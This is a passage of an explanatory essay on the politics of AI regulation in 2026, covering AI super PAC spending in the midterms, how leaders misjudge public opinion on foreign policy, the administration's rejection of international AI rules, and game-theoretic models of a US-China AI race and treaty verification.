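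It may have, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a swing that large would have helped their candidates whatever they said about data centers. In Texas, Abbott had also narrowed the difference between the candidates on the issue by telling the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing data center permits.

AI companies, their investors and their critics spent a lot of money on the election, much of it through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* estimates that AI companies and investors gave about $185 million to competing political committees. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million for or against candidates by November 6. Groups favoring stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million of this,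 and groups favoring lighter regulation spent $27.9 million.

Four groups matter most for judging whether AI affected the results:

- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation, with one federal law in place of separate state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- **Public First** wants binding rules for the most advanced AI developers and supports candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm.
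- **Tomorrow Together** and **Guardrails Alliance** try to defeat candidates they consider too close to the AI industry.

The table shows the results for the candidates Gage names, but omits Leading the Future's wins in safe seats and its support for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won.

| Group | Candidates | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Republicans it backed in competitive races | 0 | 3 |
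| Public First | Democrats it backed | 4 | 0 |
| Public First | Republicans it backed | 1 | 4 |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Republicans they opposed | 0 | 9 |
| Guardrails Alliance | Democrat it opposed | 0 | 1 |

Gage describes the last two groups as 11 for 11, but both opposed Husted, so they had ten different targets. Nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

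Public First's results are the best reason to doubt that AI decided these races. It backed candidates from both parties for the same cause, and all four Democrats won while four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had gained candidates many votes, more of those Republicans should have won. Party predicts almost every result in the table. The two exceptions are Pete Ricketts, a Republican whom Public First backed and who won in strongly Republican Nebraska, and Jimmy Gomez, the Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed and who lost in Los Angeles. Gomez's defeat can't be due to a swing against Republicans, but one race isn't enough to show that AI was the reason.

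A perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because groups can choose opponents who are already likely to lose. If each of the nine Republicans had an 80 percent chance of losing anyway, and their results were independent, all nine would lose about 13 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance each, that rises to about 39 percent. The real chance was probably higher, because a national swing tends to defeat vulnerable candidates together.

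Most election ads from AI groups gave voters little reason to vote on AI. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their television and digital ads largely left AI out. Ads from AI groups were mostly about health care, living costs and corruption. A group that expected AI to win votes would presumably have mentioned it more often. Even if these ads changed votes, the people who switched were not voting on AI policy.

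Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and some candidates did run ads about AI. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), called AI the most important issue and won a Senate seat. But he linked AI to jobs and the cost of living, and Democrats already held the seat.

Party primaries could be a better test, because the candidates belong to the same party. In the most prominent one of 2026, a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, Alex Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Bores supported AI safety legislation, and Leading the Future had made him its main target. But Lasher had co-sponsored the state's AI safety bill and supported a pause in building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Voters who wanted stricter rules could choose either man, so the result shows very little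 about how many votes depended on AI.

A more convincing study would compare candidates who campaigned on AI with similar candidates who didn't, in districts with similar voting histories, and check whether the first group did better than the national swing predicts. Even that study would measure the effect of promises about data centers, jobs and domestic regulation, because international AI rules do not appear to have been a major theme in any of these races. The 2026 results therefore can't show how many votes a candidate would gain or lose by supporting such rules.

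## What leaders believe voters want and how they shape it

Nobody knows how many votes a position on international AI rules would gain or lose, so politicians have to guess how many voters favor the rules and how many would let the issue decide their vote. American officials often misjudge how much support a policy has, and on foreign policy they tend to think the public is more inward-looking than it is. But congressional staff seem to have been about right on how little AI would matter in the 2026 elections.

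A wrong belief about public support can change a politician's mind. In the invented example where 65 of 100 voters favored a treaty, supporting it gained a candidate one vote in a hundred. A candidate who thought only 45 favored it, and was right about everything else, would expect to lose one vote in a hundred by supporting it.

### An isolationist public that polls don't find

In *Misreading the Public* (1999), Steven Kull and I. M. Destler compared polls with what members of Congress, their staff, officials and journalists thought the public wanted. Most of these people believed Americans wanted to withdraw from the world after the Cold War, but polls showed that most Americans still wanted to help solve international problems, as long as other countries did their share.

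This belief about the public has lasted. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of 4,852 foreign policy leaders and 13,687 American adults from 2004 to 2024. The leaders, who included officials, academics, journalists and people from think tanks, estimated what share of the public supported policies such as joining the International Criminal Court or sending weapons to Ukraine.

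Across 24 questions, the leaders' average estimate was close to actual support only once, on using force to protect oil supplies. An average of 80 percent of leaders underestimated support for policies that involved the United States more in the world, and 93 percent overestimated support for policies that involved it less. Their estimates had almost no relation to actual support. The correlation was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.58 to 0.97 in similar studies of domestic issues.

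Even leaders who favored an outward-looking foreign policy underestimated how many citizens agreed with them. Kertzer and colleagues think that leaders rely on a stereotype of an isolationist public. Projection, the tendency to assume that others agree with you, can't be the main explanation in foreign policy, because it would have led these leaders to overestimate agreement. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, an interview about research on unelected political elites, does describe a large and persistent projection effect.

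They tested this in 2018 with a scenario in which an African country had invaded a weaker neighbor and was killing civilians. Half of the respondents read that NATO supported sending troops to push out the invaders, and half read that NATO opposed it. NATO's backing raised the public's support for American military action by 19 percentage points, but leaders guessed that it would raise it by only 4. When NATO backed the action, leaders underestimated public support by 43 points. Ordinary Americans also guessed too low, but by about 15 points less, so the leaders' expertise evidently did not help them judge public opinion.

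*Why Do Opinion Leaders Misjudge Public Attitudes* (2019), a Duck of Minerva blog post by one of the researchers, responds to political scientist Kenneth Schultz's critique of this finding about military force. One reason to doubt the finding is that a poll records what people think before a war, while an experienced official may be thinking about how they will feel after the first hundred deaths. An estimate that is too low for today could then be a reasonable forecast of later support. This defense is weaker for trade or the International Criminal Court, where no casualties would turn people against the policy.

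Leaders' decisions can be affected when they misjudge public opinion. After American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, the Clinton administration announced that it would withdraw from Somalia. The communication scholar Cori Dauber argues that officials did this because they presumed the public would turn against the mission, even though polls showed Americans were far more willing to stay than the White House thought.

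Other officials may misjudge how much the public supports a policy but correctly judge how little it affects votes. Barack Obama recalls in his memoirs that his chief of staff argued against intervening in Libya in 2011 and doubted that voters had punished the Democrats in the midterms for doing too little in the Middle East. He was probably right, and a poll showing majority support for the intervention would not have shown otherwise.

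No published study appears to have asked American officials how many voters they think want an AI treaty. If officials hold the usual stereotype of voters, they will guess too low. Their error could be smaller than it was for the International Criminal Court, because Americans are split between international and national AI rules. Existing surveys of officials also mostly questioned people who would not make the decision, and presidents have their own pollsters.

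### Who politicians hear from

Politicians misjudge voters on domestic issues too, but in a different direction. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 state politicians in 2012 and 2014. On nine issues, politicians from both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. A possible reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their legislators in those years.

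Congressional staff made similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) asked senior staffers in 2016 to estimate public opinion in their own states and districts on issues such as the minimum wage and the repeal of the Affordable Care Act, then compared their estimates with actual opinion. Staffers who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted views of what constituents wanted. This is a correlation, so some offices may have sought out business groups because they already agreed with them.

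British politicians seem to use newspapers in a similar way. In an article for the University of East Anglia, Heaton describes the "Daily Mail test", in which members of parliament imagine how a tabloid would present a policy before they decide on it. The research he reports found that politicians' assumptions about the media's influence appeared to shape foreign policy more than the coverage itself did, so a minister could drop a policy because of expected coverage before any had appeared.

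If politicians' beliefs about voters depend on whom they meet, they could overestimate or underestimate support for AI. A politician who mostly meets technology companies may conclude that voters want AI to develop quickly. One who has just faced 300 angry residents at a meeting about a data center may conclude that voters hate AI altogether. Neither would learn much about whether voters want an agreement with other countries.

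### What congressional staff expected in 2026

Before the midterms, senior congressional staff named the three issues they thought would matter most to Americans deciding how to vote. Six percent included AI and data centers, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. The table shows the percentage who named each leading issue, with AI for comparison.

| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | All staff |
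|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and living costs | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Economy | 68 | 80 | 74 |
| Health care | 55 | 20 | 37 |
| Foreign policy and national security | 16 | 29 | 23 |
| Immigration | 22 | 14 | 18 |
| Trade and tariffs | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| Energy | 8 | 19 | 14 |
| AI and data centers | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The format left little room for AI. Staffers used more than half of all their choices on inflation and the economy, which overlap, so the average staffer had only about 1.3 choices left for everything else. Some staffers may also have been thinking of data centers when they chose energy or the cost of living.

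Still, the staffers are probably right. AI and data centers came last in the exit poll that asked voters to rate five issues, and only 1 percent told Cygnal that AI had driven their vote. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, the AI safety supporter who had lost his primary. AI ranked last of the 13 issues that voters said they cared about. This result is more believable because Bores's group had good reason to hope AI would rank higher.

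The Punchbowl survey gives a reason to doubt that politicians would act if they only knew how popular AI regulation is, as campaigners sometimes suggest. A staffer could learn that 80 percent of the district wants stricter rules, believe it, and still reasonably advise a member of Congress to talk about prices. In the invented example, correcting the candidate's mistake about support is worth only two votes in a hundred.

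However, the national ranking could mislead staff in some districts. A representative whose district has three planned data centers may face many voters who care about little else. A few offices could be very worried about AI even though only 6 percent of staff named it.

### Experiments on legislators

Experiments can test whether politicians respond to public opinion once they know it. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) asked current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to consider a hypothetical crisis. In the scenario, ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border to take hostages, and some had escaped back into Lebanon. The government was considering an attack on their bases, and the security establishment was divided.

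Only the description of public opinion varied. Half of the members read that more than 75 percent of voters wanted the attack and that citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives in support of it. The other half read that the same share opposed the attack and that citizens were demonstrating and writing against it. Members were more willing to attack when the public was in favor. They also expected a government that went against the public to suffer heavy political damage, such as losing support in the polls or seats at an election.

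The study's *Supplementary Information* reports that 87 people took part, 30 percent of those the researchers could contact. With about 43 people in each group, support would have to differ by roughly 20 points between the groups for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The effect was probably large, then, though small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. About three quarters of the participants had already left the Knesset and had no seat to lose. Their answers may reflect their memories of political life or a belief that governments should follow the public on war.

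In an experiment published in 2022, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia varied the information about public opinion that British members of parliament received. Xu et al. cite this experiment and the Israeli study in *We Only Care What You Do Not Who You Are* as evidence that leaders are more likely to pursue foreign policies that have public support.

The effect was smaller among American foreign policy practitioners. Peez and Bethke (2023), in *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?*, asked 253 of them about sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Some first saw real polls in which the public strongly favored more sanctions. Support for increasing sanctions was 8.3 points higher among those who saw the polls (76.3 percent) than among those who did not (68.0 percent).

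Peez and Bethke argue that the effect is notable because many practitioners already knew what the public thought and most already favored more sanctions. Their point is fair, since the information seems to have persuaded about a quarter of those who would otherwise not have supported more sanctions. But if the two groups were the same size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 20 points.

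### From war to technical agreements

These experiments show that politicians can respond to public opinion on foreign policy, but they are weak evidence that politicians would respond to polls on an AI treaty. The Israeli members read about demonstrations and letters as well as polls, so the public in the scenario cared a great deal, and the experiment can't show whether the 75 percent figure alone would have influenced them. The effect was smaller in the American experiment, which used only polls, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

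The Knesset members also had to choose whether to attack, and anyone could see which side they took. A senator who learns that most voters want an AI treaty can say that AI needs guardrails without committing to a treaty. Technical agreements also involve choices on which the public has no opinion, such as how much computing power a company may use before inspectors have to visit. Officials may sincerely feel that a poll can't help them with such questions.

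Some leaders may expect to gain politically from refusing a popular treaty. A president who rejects limits on American AI can look tough on China, which may appeal even to voters who would have preferred the treaty. Better information about public support for the treaty wouldn't change the decision of a leader who expects this.

A useful experiment would tell legislators that 75 percent of their constituents favor a treaty on advanced AI, then tell some of them that 2 percent would change their vote over it and others that 15 percent would. If only the legislators given the 15 percent figure became more willing to support the treaty, campaigners would know to spend less on polls about support.

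### Leaders as a source of opinion

Leaders also influence voters' views. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or expert that people use to form their own view. A Republican who has never thought about AI treaties might hear that Donald Trump opposes them and decide to oppose them too, without learning what the treaties would do. This saves time and works well enough if Trump's aims are similar to the voter's.

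John Zaller thought that people answer polls from whatever half-formed thoughts come to mind, and that many of those thoughts come from political leaders. People who follow politics hear more of what leaders say, and they mostly accept messages that fit their existing loyalties. When leaders of both parties agree, the people who pay the most attention are the most likely to share the leaders' view. When the parties disagree, attentive Democrats and Republicans move apart, while people who pay little attention change less.

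Adam Berinsky applied this idea to American wars in *In Time of War* (2009). He argued that divisions between party leaders explained support for wars better than casualties or other events did. Voters could also take their cue from the opposing party's leader. Many Democrats came to oppose the Iraq War although leading Democrats sent mixed messages, and Berinsky argued that George W. Bush's support for the war was enough to turn them against it. Trump's opposition to AI rules could likewise make some Democrats favor them, even if Democratic leaders said nothing.

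If leaders create most opinions about foreign policy, those opinions can't constrain leaders much. A president who found a treaty inconvenient could talk supporters out of wanting it. The backlash for abandoning it would then come mainly from voters in the other party, most of whom were never going to vote for the president's party.

Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff replied in 2017 that the public often disagrees with leaders on foreign policy, which would be strange if people just repeated what leaders told them. They argued that people may know little about the world but still have general values, such as how willing they are to use force or cooperate with other countries. In their five survey experiments, learning the views of ordinary people like themselves affected respondents at least as much as learning the views of political leaders.

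Those peers could have gotten their views from politicians, and reading a line in a survey differs from talking with a neighbor. But other evidence supports Kertzer and Zeitzoff. Officials failed for decades to persuade the public on several prominent foreign policy issues, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people's general views on cooperation predicted whether they preferred international AI rules.

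Cues can also come from international bodies. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) suggests that approval from such bodies might sway the public more than elites, who already know more about foreign policy. But in the NATO experiment, the endorsement affected both groups about equally. An endorsement by allies might therefore help a treaty's backers, and officials would probably underestimate how much.

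Voters probably take cues from leaders more on AI treaties than on data centers. A treaty is new and abstract, so people have little to go on besides party and general values. Residents can see a data center and read their own electricity bills, and most Republicans opposed having one in their community even though a Republican president wanted the country to stay ahead in AI.

### The China argument and the party gap

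Leaders can use the claim that slowing down would hand victory to China to lower support for AI rules. The claim seems to persuade some people. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points after people considered the threat from China. But the same people answered before and after, and some may have changed their answer because the question made the expected answer obvious. A control group that answered twice without hearing about China would show how much of the increase was due to the argument.

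The argument did not produce a majority against rules in the Maryland survey or the Change Research poll, which came closest to testing it. But respondents encountered it only briefly, in a survey question. Hearing it every week for a year from a president they trust could have a larger effect. Researchers could test whether the speaker matters by attributing the argument to Trump for some respondents, to a Democratic senator for others and to nobody for the rest.

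If voters were already following their leaders on AI, the gap between the parties should have widened during 2026, as Trump resisted a slowdown. Some comparisons fit that pattern. In summer 2025, Republicans and Democrats differed by only 2 points on the autonomous weapons treaty and 3 on testing AI programs. In May 2026, they differed by about 20 points on whether to coordinate with other countries on AI, and in September by 22 points on whether AI was developing too fast.

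But the later questions were different, and more likely to divide the parties in any year. Republicans have long been warier of international cooperation, and asking whether AI is moving too fast while Trump is president may sound like asking how well he is doing. Democratic and Republican voters still agreed on other questions in September 2026. Gold reports that both groups said the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The wording makes it hard to disagree, so this doesn't show that the parties want the same policy.

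The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the gap widened during 2026. Finding out would require asking the same question in the same way at the start and end of the year. Zaller's account also gives a reason to expect little change so far, because Republicans heard conflicting messages. Trump warned against falling behind China, while Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told regulators to stop issuing data center permits.

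A specific treaty would probably divide voters more than AI in general has, because each party's leaders would have to take a side. If a Democratic president proposed one and Republican leaders attacked it, Republican support could fall quickly. Trump's supporters mostly stayed with him when critics said he had broken his promises on trade with China, so many of them would probably accept an AI agreement with China if he signed it. A Republican president is therefore best able to win over the treaty's likely opponents.

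## Why governments put competition and security first

A president may refuse an AI treaty even when he knows he will lose votes over it, because voters are only one of the pressures on a leader. The Trump administration's main competing concern is China. Competition with China is a good reason for the United States not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to reject an agreement that both countries could verify.

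The president also has wide freedom to act on AI, often using information that voters can't see. The companies that AI rules would affect are few and well organized. In September 2026, though, the heads of several of those companies asked for a slowdown, and the president refused.

### What the administration has said

Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS notes that no other country pushed back in this way. The administration thinks that global rules would slow innovation and that China has growing influence over the bodies that would write them. Kratsios also described concern about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, as an "ideological fixation".

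A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and said the country was integrating AI into its armed forces. It also called compliance with existing arms control agreements essential, so the administration was objecting to international control of AI rather than to arms control in general.

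The administration does want to influence how other countries use AI, but through exports. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios urged other governments to build their own AI systems from American components, with help from a new World Bank fund and Peace Corps volunteers, according to the White House. CSIS describes this approach as setting standards by spreading American technology.

Competition has also limited what the administration does at home. In May 2026 Trump called off signing an order on testing new AI models because he worried it could weaken America's lead over China, as The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026) reports. The version he signed two weeks later set up a voluntary program for government testing 30 days before a model's release. The earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

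Trump's refusals became blunter in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters on September 13. Two weeks later, he compared fears about AI to a hoax and, following Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, ruled out working with China on the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). By then, Gold wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), the White House and its allies were "lonely" in opposing ground rules.

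### The case against restraint

Supporters of this policy believe the leading country has the most to lose by slowing down. In June 2026 the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated that the US led China by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could end that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A one-year pause that China ignored could erase a lead that short. Sacks sees falling behind as a military danger as well as a commercial one, because he expects future armies to consist of AI-powered drones and robots.

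China might also sign an agreement and then cheat. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they can't easily show whether a data center is training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. Even supporters of international rules take this problem seriously. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the meeting where Kratsios spoke, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio tells the Security Council that agreements have to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers are still developing the technology to verify them.

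Inspections also pose a security risk, because an inspector who can confirm that a data center is following the rules may learn military secrets there. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the transparency that would reassure a rival can also show it where to attack.

Finally, international bodies are slow. A UN advisory group proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in September 2024, and the General Assembly approved them in August 2025. That took about eleven months, which is longer than the lead that Sacks describes.

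The complaint about slowness applies more to the UN than to an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since the two could negotiate without the other 191 member governments. The claim about the lead depends on what winning means. On a podcast quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sacks defined it as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and software. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, describing a similar goal of running as much of the world's AI work as possible on American models and hardware. A treaty that limited the training of the most dangerous future models would not stop American companies from selling their existing ones, so it would threaten a lead in sales much less than a military lead.

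### The race as a game

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, makes the competition argument more precise. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes a game in which two countries, a leader and a follower, each choose whether to pause or continue the most advanced AI development. Here, the leader stands for the United States and the follower for China. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

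| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from invented assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 90 percent of 3 (1 for survival plus 2 for its half of control), minus 0.2, which is 2.5.

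If China pauses, the United States gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If China advances, the United States gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. The same is true for China, so each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries advance and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 from a joint pause.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result by assuming that a government's security rises with its own AI capability and falls with its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure. But if the rival's progress matters exactly as much as the country's own, an equal pause by both leaves each as secure as before. Even a small gain in safety would then make the joint pause worthwhile.

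### What verification changes

Verification makes cheating less attractive. Suppose both countries have agreed to pause and one secretly advances. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and both get 1.0. If it doesn't, the cheater gets 3.2. In this example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. The cheater can then expect 68 percent of 3.2 plus 32 percent of 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no more than it would get by keeping the agreement.

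That is a lower standard than critics of AI treaties usually have in mind, but a government that tried a secret program anyway would still have a two-in-three chance of going undetected. A defense minister would probably want a much higher chance of detection. To raise it to 90 percent under Gan's assumptions, each country would have to give up about 5.2 on the same scale, more than three times the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause.

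An agreement also becomes harder to enforce over time if countries keep adding computer chips during the pause, because a secret program that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. In Gan's main example, China begins six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a paused United States, because it loses the benefit of copying American advances as it gets closer. If it started two years into the pause, it would need less than six months. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

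Gan chose these values for illustration and says that some have no evidence behind them, so the dates are not forecasts. The figure for the cost of monitoring also leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, and including them could easily double it. A government can accept all of Gan's reasoning and still conclude that inspections would cost too much.

But in the model, the United States also has a reason to negotiate while it is ahead, because a large lead gives a country time to discover cheating and respond. If China stayed six months behind but had as much computing power as the United States, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the agreement would never be worthwhile. Trump has treated the American lead as a reason not to cooperate, though cooperation might become harder if the lead shrinks.

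### What shared danger changes

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that gets ahead does well despite the risk of catastrophe. If advancing alone is dangerous enough, the country that gets ahead no longer does well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest to build superintelligence in which winning safely is worth 1 and racing carries a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which harms both countries. A country that pauses puts safety first but may still win later.

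The table applies their formula to two evenly matched countries for which losing safely has a value of zero. It shows the value of each choice to one country at different levels of harm from losing control. A harm of 4 means losing control is four times as bad as winning is good.

| Harm from losing control | Pause if rival pauses | Race if rival pauses | Pause if rival races | Race if rival races |
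|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

With a harm of 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With a harm of 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs a treaty. With a harm of 4, each country does best by copying the other, so a country that expects its rival to race will race too, even though both would rather pause together than race together.

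*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the real race resembles this middle case, which it calls a trust dilemma. Verification could then work even if it were far from perfect, because neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the worry that a country might suddenly abandon such an agreement and win before anyone could respond. With nearly constant monitoring, though, that country might have only hours to win before others responded.

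Leaders act on how dangerous they believe AI to be, so the beliefs of a few officials matter a great deal. For a president who thinks talk of catastrophe is a hoax, the first row of the table applies, and racing makes sense. Amodei and Bengio would presumably estimate the harm to be much higher. A poll showing that most voters want a treaty would not settle that disagreement, but a serious accident or a convincing private briefing might.

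Roussel and colleagues' model also contradicts the claim that the leader has the most to lose by restraint. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both countries behave alike, racing against a paused rival raises that to only 97 percent. That 9-point gain isn't worth a 15 percent risk of losing control. The country that is behind has much more to gain by racing, so it is harder to persuade to pause. Some of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause. Their result also depends heavily on the 15 percent figure, and with a risk of 1 percent, a leader might well prefer to race.

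### Two negotiations at once

These games treat each country as a single player, but a president negotiating a treaty also has to satisfy people at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one level, while at the other each needs approval from legislators, parties, the military and other domestic groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

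Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many surprise inspections each may make of the other's data centers every year. If enough senators would approve a treaty with at least 12, and the Chinese leadership would accept up to 20, the two countries could agree on any number from 12 to 20. But if a few senators whose votes are essential insist on at least 25, no agreement is possible, even if most Americans would be happy with 15.

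Negotiators can use critics at home as a bargaining tool. An American negotiator might tell Beijing that the Senate will reject anything less than the United States is demanding, and a Chinese negotiator might reply that the army will never allow that much. If both are exaggerating, they could fail to reach an agreement that both countries would have accepted.

A leader who doesn't want an agreement can blame foreign governments when speaking to voters, and domestic opposition when speaking to foreign governments. A US president, for example, can tell voters that China would cheat and tell Beijing that the Senate would never approve. For Trump, the first excuse has mostly been enough. Leaders can also use international negotiations to overcome opposition at home. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Putnam's main example, Jimmy Carter and West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt used promises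 to each other to win approval for policies that faced strong domestic opposition.

Putnam also pointed out that the negotiator has a veto. A treaty that both the Senate and Beijing would accept still fails if the president doesn't want it. This seems to have been the main obstacle in 2026, since the White House never got far enough to find out what the Senate would accept. Voters who helped persuade wavering senators would make little difference until the president also had a reason to negotiate.

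Roussel and colleagues mention a related problem that their model leaves out. A governing party that faces a presidential election every four years may choose policies that help it win but harm the country later. Industry would notice the costs of a treaty immediately, but the main benefit would be preventing a disaster.

### Discretion and secrets

The president doesn't need a new law to take strong action on AI. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the White House had to use export control laws because the country had no laws specifically on AI safety. The administration was therefore willing to restrain an American company when it saw an immediate security threat, and it could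 lift the ban when it chose.

Presidential control also extends to information about AI. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the government's main center for testing advanced AI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. If the president's staff see test results first, they have more influence over what Congress and the public learn.

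Voters can't easily check claims about China either. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", while Sacks puts the lead at six to nine months. PolitiFact found that the answer depends on what you measure. In 2022, 57 percent of the most elite AI researchers worked in the United States, but China has an advantage in generating the electricity that data centers need. An official who has read secret estimates of Chinese progress may know better than any of these sources, but may also be wrong, as American intelligence agencies were in 2002 when they reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

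Security officials also have an incentive to refuse treaties, even if they are honest and well informed. If they recommended a pause and China gained a military advantage during it, people would quickly blame them. But if they argued against a treaty that would have prevented an accident, few people would know about their role.

Administration officials have sometimes taken different positions. The Daily Signal reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested requiring approval for advanced AI models, as is done for new drugs. Supporters of rapid AI development objected that this could make the United States lose the race with China. The order Trump signed in June contained no such requirement.

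### When the industry asked to slow down

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. For example, a rule might cost five AI companies $10 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $200 each. Its total benefit would be $60 billion, more than its total cost of $50 billion. But each company would gladly spend $100 million to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would give up a weekend to defend a $200 benefit.

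The AI industry has this advantage, and its companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Some of its investors, including Sacks, have also worked in government. These facts don't by themselves show that Trump refused a slowdown because the industry wanted him to.

The events of September 2026 don't fit that account well. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and two of his biggest rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported him. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated that they agreed. Garekar reports that Trump questioned why business leaders would ask for regulation that might bankrupt them, and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

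Other parts of the industry opposed the slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, thinks people exaggerate the risks. Trump repeated his "hoax" remark in a live phone call to Huang at a conference in Los Angeles. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", an attempt to use rules to hold back newer competitors. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks also suggested an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off the debate, was "orchestrated".

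The accusation of self-interest deserves to be taken seriously because a leading company can gain from rules that freeze everyone's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Self-interest wouldn't make the rules bad, though, since a sincere safety advocate could ask for the same ones.

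Sacks also told the companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, just as a country that pauses alone may lose its lead. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination between companies face legal difficulties and need government support. Under his proposal, each company would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last, "to the extent this is possible".

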